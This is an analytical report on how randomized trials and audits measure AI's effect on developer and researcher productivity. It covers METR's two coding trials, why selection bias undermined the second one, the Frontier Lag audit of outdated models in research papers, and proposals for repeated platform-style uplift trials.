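### Why forecasters care about coding speed

AI companies employ many programmers, so a model that makes programmers faster may help a company release its next model sooner. METR treats AI's effect on developer productivity as important for estimating how much AI is accelerating AI research.

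Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues dispute some of his assumptions, shows how one estimate leads to the other. Suppose researchers spend a share β of their time on code, AI multiplies the amount of code they produce by M, and their other work stays the same. In a standard economic model, their total output is then multiplied by

U = M^β.

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding took half their time before AI, U is √8, or about 2.8. AI progress also depends on computing power, so Kwa uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that multiplies the overall pace by U^0.55 × K^0.45, where K is the growth in computing power. With K unchanged, a U of 2.8 makes progress about 1.8 times as fast, and a U of about 3.5 would double the pace.

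The weakest input is M, because AI can write longer code that does no more. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, Kwa's estimate of U falls to about 2. He took the 1.83 from METR's first trial (interval 1.22 to 2.57), and he warns that current models may lengthen code by a different amount than the early 2025 models did. A randomized trial avoids the problem by setting the tasks in advance and measuring how long people take to do them.

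### The first trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real tasks from the project, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and broke up any that would take more than two hours. The developer then forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. After the forecasts, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on each task, so each developer served as their own control.

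On tasks assigned by coin flip to allow AI, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features. On the other tasks they could not use generative AI, but they could still use their search engines, some of which use AI in the background.

The researchers measured the change in completion time,

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1,

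so a negative S means that AI saves time. The developers completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The raw averages gave S = +34%. By the developers' own earlier forecasts, however, the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder. After adjusting for this, the team estimated that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%.

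The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After finishing, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside forecasters were further off, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine-learning experts 38%.

To find out why AI had slowed developers down, the team labelled 143 hours of screen recordings. With AI allowed, developers spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues found evidence that five factors contributed to the slowdown, including the developers' deep knowledge of their projects and the projects' size. They cautioned that AI might well speed up people working on small or unfamiliar projects, and that later models might speed up even these developers.

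Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, suspected a steep learning curve, since more than half the developers had never used Cursor and the one with over 50 hours of Cursor experience worked faster with AI. Nate Rush, one of the trial's lead researchers, replied that other studies had found speedups among developers with no more experience than those in the trial. He also pointed out that heavy users of AI might become worse at programming without it. That would raise the measured speedup even if the AI had not improved, which makes it hard to choose the right baseline.

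METR published the paper on 10 July 2025, 136 days after Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This was shorter than the gap for Active Site's trial or the Scale AI study.

### The second trial

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. They worked on 143 code repositories, including smaller and newer ones, and submitted more than 800 tasks. METR paid $50 an hour this time. The design was otherwise much the same.

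| Trial | Developers | Change in completion time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (February–June 2025) | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second (from August 2025), returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second (from August 2025), new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

For the returning developers, the estimated effect of AI changed from a slowdown to a speedup of about the same size. But both confidence intervals in the second trial include zero, and the ten developers who returned may differ from the six who did not. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) wrote that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier. They based this on conversations with participants, and described their own data as "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

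### Why METR distrusted the new data

During 2025, many open-source developers began using agentic tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which carry out a coding task in many steps while the developer does something else. Their use of these tools affected the trial at several stages.

METR's problems began with recruitment. More developers than before said they did not want to do half their work without AI, even for pay, so METR was missing the people with the highest expectations of AI. One developer from the first trial was torn between wanting to help update the evidence and enjoying AI too much to give it up.

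Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did join told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Other tasks dropped out after random assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers abandon tedious tasks in only one condition, the finished tasks in the two conditions are no longer alike.

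The remaining difficulty was measuring task time, because a developer who starts an agent on one task and works on another in the meantime has no obvious way to say how long the first one took. If developers recorded all the hours until the agent finished, AI would look slow, while recording only the minutes they spent on the task themselves would make AI look fast.

METR had also cut pay by two-thirds, which probably made developers less willing to accept tasks they disliked. METR concluded from interviews that higher expectations of AI were the main cause of the selection. But because pay and expectations changed together, the trial cannot show how much each contributed.

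Withheld tasks affect the result. In a hypothetical example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI.

| Tasks | Time without AI | Time with AI | Submitted to the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight routine tasks | 60 minutes each | 57 minutes each | Yes |
| Two tasks that suit AI | 60 minutes each | 15 minutes each | No |

All ten tasks would take 600 minutes without AI and 486 with it, a saving of 19%. The trial covers only the eight routine tasks, which take 480 minutes without AI and 456 with it, so it measures a saving of 5%. If a second developer also has ten one-hour tasks, does each in half the time with AI, and refuses to take part, the true saving for the two people together is over a third, but the trial still measures 5%. Recruiting a thousand more people who behave like the first developer would narrow the confidence interval without correcting the estimate.

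In general, if withheld tasks make up a share w of people's working time, measured without AI, the true change is

E = (1 − w) × E_submitted + w × E_withheld.

For METR's new developers, AI changed completion time by an estimated −4% on the work they submitted. If they withheld 10% of their work and AI cut the time on it by 75%, the true change would be −11%. If they withheld 20%, it would be −18%. The share of work withheld is unknown. METR reported that 30% to 50% of developers held back at least one task, but that figure is a poor guide to how much work they held back. METR thinks that selection affected a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but that its estimate is probably a lower bound on the true speedup.

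That conclusion depends on developers having withheld the tasks on which AI actually helps most. They chose those tasks by how much time they expected AI to save, and the developers in the first trial had expected large savings but were slower with AI. If expected savings were unrelated to real savings, the withheld tasks would be much like the others, and leaving them out would cause no bias. Some connection seems likely, because a person who expects to save 18 hours on a task has probably seen AI do something similar. But we can't tell from the developers' estimates how large the bias is.

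### When nobody will be the control

Researchers can normally replace a late study with a newer one, but METR's experience shows that waiting can make this impossible. Forecasters most want to know the uplift of a tool's heaviest users, who are also the first to refuse to work without it. METR's 2025 paper had already listed this as a possible bias, because developers who rely heavily on AI might be less likely to take part.

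A control arm also costs more as models improve. If a task takes 20 hours by hand and two hours with AI, then at $50 an hour METR would pay $1,000 for the task without AI and $100 with it. Higher pay might have kept more developers in the second trial, and METR has said it may pay more in future. But better models save more time, so the pay needed to make working without AI acceptable probably rises too.

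Even if the control group is well paid, it may no longer provide the same baseline. One developer in the second trial compared working by hand to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. As Rush predicted, a trial with such developers compares AI users with AI users who have lost their tools. The first trial mostly compared AI users with developers who were still used to working by hand. Either comparison can be useful, but the results can't be treated as a single series.

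The biology trials do not yet have this problem to the same degree. Novices are not used to growing cells with AI, and few people in Active Site's control arm reported using AI. A team recruiting in 2027 might still find that its volunteers are used to asking a model about everything else. Platform trials, which keep a control arm running for years, would have to keep finding people willing to join it.

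### The old figure stays in use

Because the second trial produced no reliable replacement, people kept using the first result. *One Developer Is All You Need*, a case study, was published in May 2026, ten months after METR's paper and three months after its update. It cites the 19% slowdown in its review of current evidence on coding assistants but does not mention the second trial in that passage. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* also repeats the 19% figure, without giving the dates of the data or the models involved.

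*Vibe Coding*, a research review from August 2026, incorrectly describes the second trial as leaving the estimate for the original developers "essentially unchanged". The estimate had moved from 19% slower to 18% faster. The reviewers may have compared 19 with 18 and missed the change of sign. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about 17 months old when the review appeared.

In April 2026, Bowley warned in *METR's developer productivity research* that people were sharing METR's −18% result as proof of an 18% productivity boost, although METR had said the data were too compromised to support a reliable estimate.

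Some later work uses the first trial more carefully, citing its finding that developers misjudged their own speed. The trial is still the best available evidence on that question, because few studies have measured both the perceived and the actual effect of AI for the same people. But this evidence is ageing too, since people may have become better at judging AI's effect on their speed as they used it more.

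### METR's six alternatives

In its February post METR listed six other ways of studying productivity. Three of them still require people to work without AI.

| Approach | How it works | Do people have to work without AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive experiments | Developers take part for a limited period, possibly for higher pay | Yes |
| Fixed-task experiments | Everyone does the same set task, with or without AI | Yes |
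| Developer-level experiments | Each person uses AI for all tasks or for none | Yes |
| Observational data | Researchers study code records and transcripts of AI use | No |
| Questionnaires | Workers estimate their own gains | No |
| Evaluations | AI agents attempt the tasks alone | No |

More people might agree to a short experiment, since they would give up AI for days instead of months. Giving participants a fixed task prevents them from choosing which work to submit, but it is less realistic because nobody has years of familiarity with an invented task. Assigning each developer to one condition for all their work also stops them from withholding individual tasks, but METR expects more developers to refuse to take part, because half of them would have to work entirely without AI. This design would also need more participants to detect the same effect, because the differences between developers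 are much larger than the differences between two halves of one developer's work.

The approaches without a control arm are faster and cheaper, but they all rely on the worker or another AI model to estimate what would have happened without AI.

### Transcripts and a survey

METR (2026) tried using observational data on its own staff shortly before it announced the problems with the trial. A researcher took 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions from seven staff members in January and asked an AI model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work. The estimates were 1.5 to 13 times as long as the time the staff had actually spent. METR published the results on 17 February, within weeks of the sessions.

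The researcher treats these figures as a soft upper bound. The AI judge's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of human estimates and tended to be too high, but there were only 34 human estimates to check them against. In one small sample, tasks that the staff member would not have done without AI made up about 47% of the estimated human time. The person with the largest savings ran more than two main agents at once on average, which suggests that a trial that times tasks one after another may miss part of the benefit.

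In *Task Substitution and Uplift*, METR (2026) explains why time savings on the tasks people choose when they have AI overstate the gain. Suppose an engineer writes four documents and four code changes in an eight-hour day, each taking an hour. AI then halves the time for a code change, and the engineer switches to four documents and eight code changes. With AI, the old day's work would take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. Without AI, the new day's work would take 12 hours instead of eight, an uplift of 50%. If the engineer divides the time sensibly, the increase in the value of the work lies between the two. The range widens quickly as AI improves. In an example where AI makes code changes five times faster, the uplift is 67% on the old work and 200% on the new, and the gain in value is 124%.

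METR surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026, asking separately about AI's effect on their speed and on the value of their work. It published the results on 11 May. The median respondent thought that AI made them three times as fast, while the medians on three questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Respondents also estimated the effect on value in different years, with medians of 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. They expected a median of 2.5 times for March 2027.

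METR gives several reasons to treat its survey results with caution. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. It looked closely at the seven respondents who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. The work was publicly visible in two of those cases, and METR was confident that both respondents had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

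The first trial gives a rough idea of how far off such answers could be. Its developers thought they took 80% of the normal time when they took 119%, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey's respondents overstated value by the same factor, the range of 1.4 to 2 would fall to about 0.9 to 1.3, and it would be unclear whether AI had helped. The error may have changed since early 2025, and it may not apply to value as it does to speed.

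Studies of code records also show that measured productivity gains depend on which output is counted. According to IT Brew, researchers at MIT and Wharton found that agents working alongside developers increased lines of code by 741% and proposed code changes by 65%, but software releases by only 20%. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports a Harvard study in which developers wrote 30% more code with no statistically significant rise in completed software, while the average review time grew from about seven days to ten and a half. Forecasts of how fast AI companies could improve their models would therefore differ greatly depending on whether they used lines of code or finished products.

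### Results since the second trial

METR has since measured acceleration inside an AI company more directly. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, its researchers drew on non-public information from the company. According to Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they concluded that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

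The assessment had almost no lag, since it described the company as it was a month earlier. But it compared one period with another instead of randomizing, so anything else that changed between them, such as the supply of computing power, could account for part of the difference. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

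METR's newest experiment returns to fixed tasks but compares two AI models, so nobody has to work without AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a research note dated 30 November 2026, describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

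Developers who would refuse to work by hand may well accept a slightly older model, so this design could outlast the one it replaces. It measures the difference between two models on a single task. To turn the 1.8 into an uplift over working without AI, a forecaster would have to multiply it by the uplift from Opus 4.6, which no trial has measured. The pilot was already out of date when it appeared, because Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June, 174 days earlier, and had replaced it twice since.

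## The size of the lag across the studies and in the wider literature

Apart from Anthropic's pre-release tests, the human studies covered so far came out four to twelve months after the newest model they tested. The last column of the table gives the capability gap on the day of publication.

| Study | Newest model tested | Fieldwork | Published | Lag at publication | Gap at publication (ECI points) |
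|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND planning exercise | Unnamed, available in summer 2023 | August–September 2023, going by dated chats | 25 January 2024 | At least 4 months | Unknown |
| OpenAI GPT-4 study | GPT-4, June 2023 snapshot | Between June 2023 and January 2024 | 31 January 2024 | 232 days | About 0 |
| METR developer trial | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February–June 2025 | 10 July 2025 | 136 days | About 5 |
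| Los Alamos pilot | o1 | Probably February–June 2025 | December 2025 | About 12 months | About 12 |
| Active Site laboratory trial | GPT-5 | 26 June–22 August 2025 | 18 February 2026 | 195 days | 5.9 |
| Scale AI and SecureBio study | Claude Opus 4 | About late April–late June 2025 | 26 February 2026 | 280 days | About 9 |
| Anthropic planning trial | Claude Mythos Preview, early snapshot | Before release | With the model, 2026 | None | None |
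| METR fixed-task pilot | Claude Fable 5 | Between June and November 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 174 days | About 10 |

Several entries are estimates. RAND's gap would be close to zero if one of its unnamed models was GPT-4. The gap for METR's developer trial is the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0) and o3 (147.1). The Los Alamos gap is Epoch's trend of 14 points a year applied to the ten months after the launch of Deep Research. The gap for METR's pilot compares a September score for Fable 5 with a more recent top score, and could be a few points out because Epoch rescores every model in each edition. The pilot compared two models, so it is not strictly an uplift study, but it shows how far behind a six-month lag can leave a result in 2026. The table omits METR's second developer trial because METR did not trust the trial's estimate.

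### Which part of the lag was longest

In the two larger biology studies, by Hong and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, most of the lag came after the last session. At least five months of the Los Alamos team's ten-to-twelve-month lag also came after its last session.

METR's developer trial had one of the shortest lags, although its fieldwork took longer than Active Site's. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in late February 2025, around the time the developers started work, and Becker and colleagues published within about 40 days of the last tasks. Fieldwork therefore accounted for at least 70% of the lag. If METR had needed 180 days to publish, as Active Site did, the paper would have come out in late November or December 2025, with a gap of 11 to 13 points instead of 5. METR's main result came from task times and the paper needed no biosecurity review, which probably made it easier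 to publish quickly.

Most of RAND's lag may have come before fieldwork. If its newest model was GPT-4, five months passed between the model's release and the first dated chat, and another four between the last dated chat and publication. OpenAI's sessions lasted five hours at most, so most of its 232-day lag probably came from using a months-old snapshot and writing up the results. Anthropic's trial had no lag on the day it appeared, so all of its lag comes from people continuing to use the result in the months afterward.

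A study's lag in days is a poor guide to its lag in points. OpenAI's 232-day lag amounted to almost no points, Active Site's 195 days to about 6, and METR's 174 days in 2026 to about 10. A study that takes as long as earlier ones will therefore be further behind when it appears, unless progress slows again.

### Eighteen months in medicine

The teams in the table mostly chose current models on purpose, but researchers in the wider literature have less reason to. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) covers 11,628 papers on language models in healthcare, published from January 2023 to June 2026. It measures the time from the release of the newest model family named in each paper to the paper's publication. The average rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) at the start of 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months)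 in the second quarter of 2026.

Some of that rise was bound to happen, because a model that its developer no longer updates gets a quarter older every quarter. Bin Tareaf and colleagues therefore calculated that the average lag would have reached 10.92 quarters if researchers had kept using the 2023 mix of model families. Moving to newer models offset about 56% of the ageing, so the lag still grew, but more slowly.

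Randomized trials were further behind than most other kinds of study. The median trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for the median preprint. Bin Tareaf and colleagues argue that this is because of the models trial teams choose, not how long trials take. Of the trials that named a model, 62% tested a model family no longer being developed, compared with 16% of preprints. Among papers on families still under development, trials were no further behind than other studies.

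That argument is weaker than it looks, partly because only 22 trials named a family still under development. The main analysis also seems to date each paper from the family's latest release, since a separate "pessimistic" analysis assumes the earliest one. If so, a trial that used the first version of GPT-4 and took two years to publish would be treated as a test of a much newer version. A developer may also abandon a family while a trial is under way, so a trial could end up in the discontinued group because it was slow. Participants in the Active Site and Scale AI studies in the table above used current models, and the lag came mainly from the time taken to publish.

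### What the Frontier Lag audit measured

In *Frontier Lag*, an audit first published in May 2026 and revised in September, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured the distance from the frontier in ECI points instead of months. They searched OpenAlex, an open index of research papers, for work on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026, and found 112,303 candidate records. A language model read the titles and abstracts and selected 18,574 papers that tested a named model on an applied task and reported a numerical result. The audit was designed around medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, but many of the papers were from other fields.

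For each paper, the gap is

best ECI available when the researchers ran the test − best ECI among the models they tested.

The audit measures the gap at the time the researchers ran their tests, while the last column of the table above measures it at publication. Active Site gave its participants leading models throughout, so the audit's method would give it a gap of about zero.

Across the 12,668 papers for which Gringras and Salahshoor could calculate a gap, the median was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by 4.07 points a year (95% confidence interval 3.75 to 4.45). The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year over most of the period, so the models in the papers were improving by roughly 8 points a year, about two-thirds as fast.

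Papers from 2024 had a median gap of 2.21 points, while papers from 2025 onwards had a median gap of 14.01. GPT-4 was the most common model in the 2024 papers. It had led the index until February 2024, so a team could use a year-old model and still be close to the frontier.

### Guessing when the tests took place

To calculate the gap, the auditors needed to know when each team had run its tests. They could read the full text of 4,766 papers, and only 18.4% of those stated a date. For the rest they assumed a date, using

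evaluation date = the later of (publication date − 180 days) and (the tested model's release date).

The 180 days are roughly the usual time from submission to publication. Suppose a paper tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out on 1 March 2026 and gave no test date. The audit would assume a test date of 2 September 2025, when GPT-5 led with 150 points, and would record a gap of 8 points. If the team had really run the tests in May 2025, when o3 led, the gap would have been about 5 points.

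Gringras and Salahshoor repeated the calculation with other delays.

| Assumed time from testing to publication | Median gap (ECI points) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.84 | 6.03 |
| 90 days | 12.63 | 5.12 |
| 180 days (main analysis) | 10.45 | 4.07 |
| 270 days | 7.74 | 3.07 |
| 365 days | 3.83 | 1.83 |

The gap is positive and growing in every row, but its size depends heavily on the assumption. The first row assumes the tests took place on the day of publication, so it approximates the gap at publication for the whole collection. That gap is nearly 15 points, larger than the gap of any study in the first table.

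In the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with an ECI score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. One likely reason is that 180 days is too short, since it covers the time a journal takes but not the weeks or months a team spends on analysis and writing before submitting. The 3.52-point gap is close to the result for a 365-day delay, which would fit if a typical team publishes about a year after its tests.

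The 746 papers may also differ from the others. In medicine, 28% of the full texts gave a date, compared with 5% in coding, and teams that record the date may also take more care to pick a newer model. In the first version of the audit, the papers with readable full text came disproportionately from 2023 and 2024, and 2024 was the year with the smallest gap. Applying the 180-day rule to the same 746 papers would show how much of the difference comes from the assumed dates and how much from the kind of paper.

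A second guess affects the result almost as much. In 1,897 of the papers behind the main estimate, the model was just "ChatGPT", with no version, and the audit treated this as GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023. The auditors found 189 of these papers whose full text identified the model. The assumption had made the gap too large in 119 of them and made no difference in the other 70. Leaving out every paper that mentions "ChatGPT" without a version lowers the median gap to 7.49. Assuming that each mention meant the best model OpenAI then offered in ChatGPT lowers it to 2.21. The typical gap at the time of testing could therefore be anywhere from about 2 points to more than 10.

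### Old models, cheaper models and undisclosed settings

The audit separates three of the ways researchers can fall behind the frontier. The first is age, when a team tests a model that newer ones have overtaken. The second is tier, when a team tests a weaker model although the developer already offers a stronger one of about the same age, such as Claude 3 Sonnet instead of Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic released both on the same day, so a measure based only on dates would treat them as equally current.

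The audit counts a tier gap when the stronger model came from the same family, was already available, and had a release date within 90 days of the weaker one's. This applied to 4,014 papers, with a median tier gap of 12.63 points. Most of them (2,588) had tested GPT-3.5 Turbo when GPT-4 was available, so the median is the gap between those two models. It also depends on which release date is used for GPT-4. The audit's dates put the two models exactly 90 days apart, but OpenAI's own date for GPT-4 puts them 91 days apart, outside the window, which lowers the median to 8.54. On the Artificial Analysis index, the median tier gap is zero.

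The third is the model's settings. Models that can reason or use tools such as web search may do much worse with these features off. Of the full texts that tested a model capable of reasoning, 21.2% reported whether reasoning was on. Only 5.6% of those that tested a tool-capable model reported whether it had tools, and about 1% reported every setting that applied.

The audit counts these omissions but cannot convert them into ECI points, because Epoch scores each model by its best result across settings. A study that ran a strong model with reasoning off is therefore assigned the same ECI as one that used the model fully, and the audit's gap understates its distance from the frontier.

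Uplift studies have similar problems. Few of Scale AI's participants used Claude Opus 4, and many of Active Site's never uploaded a photograph. A description of the model tested in an uplift study therefore has to include what participants actually used and how they used it.

### How much of the gap is due to peer review

The first version of *Frontier Lag* attributed about a quarter of the median gap to peer review time. The September revision drops that estimate. Gringras and Salahshoor now say that the share caused by publication delay cannot be worked out from outside figures, and they do not try to divide the gap among slow publication, the cost of access and poor reporting.

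Dropping the estimate was sensible, because peer review normally happens after the tests and can't add to a team's lag on the day of testing. It can affect the audit's figure only through the assumed test dates. If every team tested its models a year before publishing, the medians in the table above suggest that about 11 of the 15 points at publication built up during the wait. If the delay was 180 days, the wait accounts for only about 4 points, and most of the gap comes from the choice of model. These figures are rough because medians don't subtract exactly. Without the actual test dates, nobody can tell whether the field mainly needs faster publication or newer models.

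### Limits of the audit

Most papers in the audit test a model on its own and are not uplift studies. Randomized trials are rare even in medicine, where Bin Tareaf and colleagues found 84 among their 11,628 papers. The audit therefore shows how current the wider literature is, but gives little evidence about uplift trials, which may take more or less time to appear than a typical benchmark paper.

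The measurements are also imperfect. The auditors estimate that their keyword search caught about 60% of the relevant papers in the two subject areas they checked. When the two auditors independently read a sample, they agreed on which model a paper had mainly tested in 72% of cases. A language model extracted the data for the full collection.

A finding isn't necessarily wrong just because the model tested was behind the frontier. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the experiments. They found no significant difference in lag between papers with negative conclusions about AI and papers with positive ones, so their results don't support the idea that old models explain the negative findings.

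Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* gives an example of how hard this is to judge. Researchers at Oxford University found that AI often gave people wrong health advice, and a newspaper columnist objected that the participants had used only GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, while OpenAI had since moved on to GPT-5.2. But the mistakes came mostly from how people asked their questions. A newer model might handle badly worded questions better, as Rodriguez and colleagues found with the questions from Active Site's trial, but people might still leave out important details, so only a new test with users could show whether the advice would improve.

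### The proposed checklist

Just over half of the abstracts in the audit (52.5%) drew conclusions about AI in general, although each paper had tested particular models. A reader who sees only the abstract can't tell how old the evidence is. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a reporting checklist, VERSIO-AI, with 13 items in four groups:

- the exact model version, how the team got access to it, and the dates of testing;
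- which tier of the model family the team tested and why, whether the paper claims to describe the frontier or a product in ordinary use, and what it compared the model with;
- whether reasoning was on and at what effort, and which tools, supporting software and prompts the team used;
- the sampling settings and number of runs, and whether the conclusion fits the evidence.

They want journals to reject any paper that omits the model version or reasoning setting, or whose claims don't match the tier tested. They estimate that meeting these requirements would add about two sentences to a paper.

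These three are not quite the right ones for measuring the evidence lag, because a forecaster needs the version and the date of testing, and a journal that followed this rule could still accept a paper with no date. The checklist's separate specification requires both the version and the date. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that they have not reconciled the two rules. The specification's rule would do more to fix the problem that most weakens their own audit.

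Active Site's trial would meet either rule, since its paper gives the models and the exact fieldwork dates. RAND's would fail on the model version, and Scale AI's would fail on the dates. An uplift study would still need to report things the checklist leaves out, such as the participants' experience with AI and the safeguards in force. The STREAM standard covers the safeguards, but its summary checklist leaves out test dates, so a developer could benefit from using both.

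Better reporting would let a reader count the lag from the right date and see whether a weak result came from an old model, a cheap one or one with its main features turned off, but it would not make any study more current. To shorten the lag, Gringras and Salahshoor want funders to pay for access to the strongest models, which can cost 10 to 100 times as much per token as smaller ones. That would help the teams that chose a model by price, but it would have done little for Active Site or Scale AI, whose participants already had some of the best models available.

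## Proposals for repeated and continuous trials

Faster publication would shorten the lag of a single study, but its result would still grow more outdated until another study replaced it. In his February 2026 post for METR, Righetti, who helped run Active Site's laboratory trial of 153 novices, proposes that researchers run in-depth trials about every six months, regardless of when developers release models.

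### Trials on their own schedule

Developers would continue to run benchmarks on every new model. Twice a year, a separate team would test several current models together to check whether benchmark scores still gave a reasonable idea of how much the models help people. Righetti accepts that a trial for every release is infeasible, but he would like trials to become more frequent over time.

Developers used to need this check less, because models scored below experts on biology questions and developers could treat those low scores as evidence of low risk. Models now beat experts on most of these tests, so developers can no longer reason this way.

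In a footnote, Righetti also suggests a continuous trial for periods when decision-makers need constant evidence. Researchers would keep recruiting participants and observe how they perform as new models come out. He doesn't describe the design further, but medical researchers have run trials of this kind for years.

Trials repeated every six months would still lag behind the newest models. If each round started with the newest models and took as long to publish as Active Site's trial, its results would be eight months behind at publication and 14 months behind when the next round replaced them. If the team published within two months of finishing each trial, the range would be four to ten months. On Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year, the slower series would be 9 to 16 points behind the frontier and the faster one 5 to 12. Active Site's 2025 result was 23 points behind by November 2026,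 so even the slower series would probably be an improvement.

### Cost and staff

Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million. Righetti compares this with two biology benchmarks, the Virology Capabilities Test at an estimated $0.4 million and LAB-Bench at $2.9 million. But evaluators can rerun a benchmark on every new model, while a new trial needs new people. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that when reviewers ask why a study didn't try another model, the researchers can only add one by recruiting another group of participants.

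Righetti replies that much of a benchmark's value lay in showing that models were worse than experts. Models beat most benchmarks within months, so the gap between benchmarks and trials in cost per year of useful life is smaller than their prices suggest. That comparison is fair for anyone who wants to rule out danger, but a trial's result also goes out of date within months, and two trials a year at the 2025 price would cost $3.8 million.

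Repeating a trial should cost less than running the first one, because the team has already designed the tasks and scoring. According to Righetti, most of the costs are fixed, and giving participants one more model is straightforward. However, to estimate that model's effect separately, which the 2025 trial could not do for GPT-5, the team needs another arm and has to pay everyone in it.

Active Site's advertisement for summer 2026, *Summer Humanities Fellow*, offered $26.25 an hour for four hours each weekday over eight weeks, plus a bonus of $230 to $2,400. That comes to $4,430 to $6,600 a person, or $0.7 million to $1.0 million for 153 people. If the 2025 participants earned about as much, between a third and a half of the trial's cost depended on the number of participants.

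Righetti thinks that a shortage of skilled staff, especially people who can manage trial operations, limits the field more than a lack of money does. Active Site's trial occupied four people for over a year. An Active Site advertisement for a research associate lists varied duties: running pilot experiments to estimate feasibility and time, preparing materials for uplift studies, and testing samples. Six months between rounds is tight if a small team has to analyse one round while preparing the next. Righetti proposes pooling efforts in dedicated teams, with AI companies funding them jointly or government AI institutes running the trials. He expects preparation to take less time now that researchers have done it once.

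### How a platform trial works

Treatments for the same disease often become available at different times. Medical researchers can test them in a platform trial, an ongoing trial in which new treatments join and old ones leave while a shared control arm continues. According to *Including non-concurrent control patients in the analysis of platform trials*, adding an arm to an existing trial takes less time and money than setting up a new one.

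RECOVERY, a British trial for people in hospital with severe Covid-19, began in March 2020 and went on to test ten treatments on adults. The table compares its main steps with what an uplift trial of the same design would do.

| Step | RECOVERY | A continuous uplift trial |
|---|---|---|
| Write one protocol | The main outcome for every treatment was death within 28 days | Every model faces the same tasks and scoring |
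| Assign newcomers by chance | Patients received usual care, alone or with a treatment then in the trial | Participants get the internet, alone or with a model then in the trial |
| Add arms | Convalescent plasma and an antibody treatment joined after the start | A new model joins soon after its release |
| Look at the results early | An independent committee reviewed the accumulating data | A committee reviews success rates that participants and staff can't see |
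| Drop arms | The investigators stopped the hydroxychloroquine arm in June 2020, having found no benefit | A model leaves once the trial has answered the question or a newer model has replaced it |

RECOVERY also announced results quickly. It stopped recruiting patients for the steroid dexamethasone on 8 June 2020 and announced eight days later that the drug reduced deaths. In the published analysis, 22.9% of 2,104 patients on dexamethasone died within 28 days, compared with 25.7% of 4,321 patients on usual care alone. Active Site took 180 days to publish after its last session. Deaths are much easier to count than laboratory successes, and the pandemic made the results more urgent, but an uplift team could also announce its main figure before finishing the full paper.

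Comparing several models with a shared control arm takes fewer participants than running a separate trial for each. Three separate trials need six arms, while one trial of three models with a shared control needs four. With 46 people in each arm, the total falls from 276 to 184. However, the three comparisons are no longer independent. If the control group happens to do badly, all three models will look more helpful than they are.

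Anthropic has already done something similar on a very small scale by comparing both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview with the same six biologists in its written planning trials.

### Looking early without raising false alarms

Each additional test of the data during a trial raises the risk of a false positive. If a treatment has no effect and analysts test it at the 5% level five times at even intervals, stopping at the first significant result, they will wrongly declare an effect about 14% of the time. Trial designers therefore set stricter significance thresholds for the early tests. One common rule for two tests requires a p-value below about 0.005 halfway through and below 0.048 at the end, which keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%.

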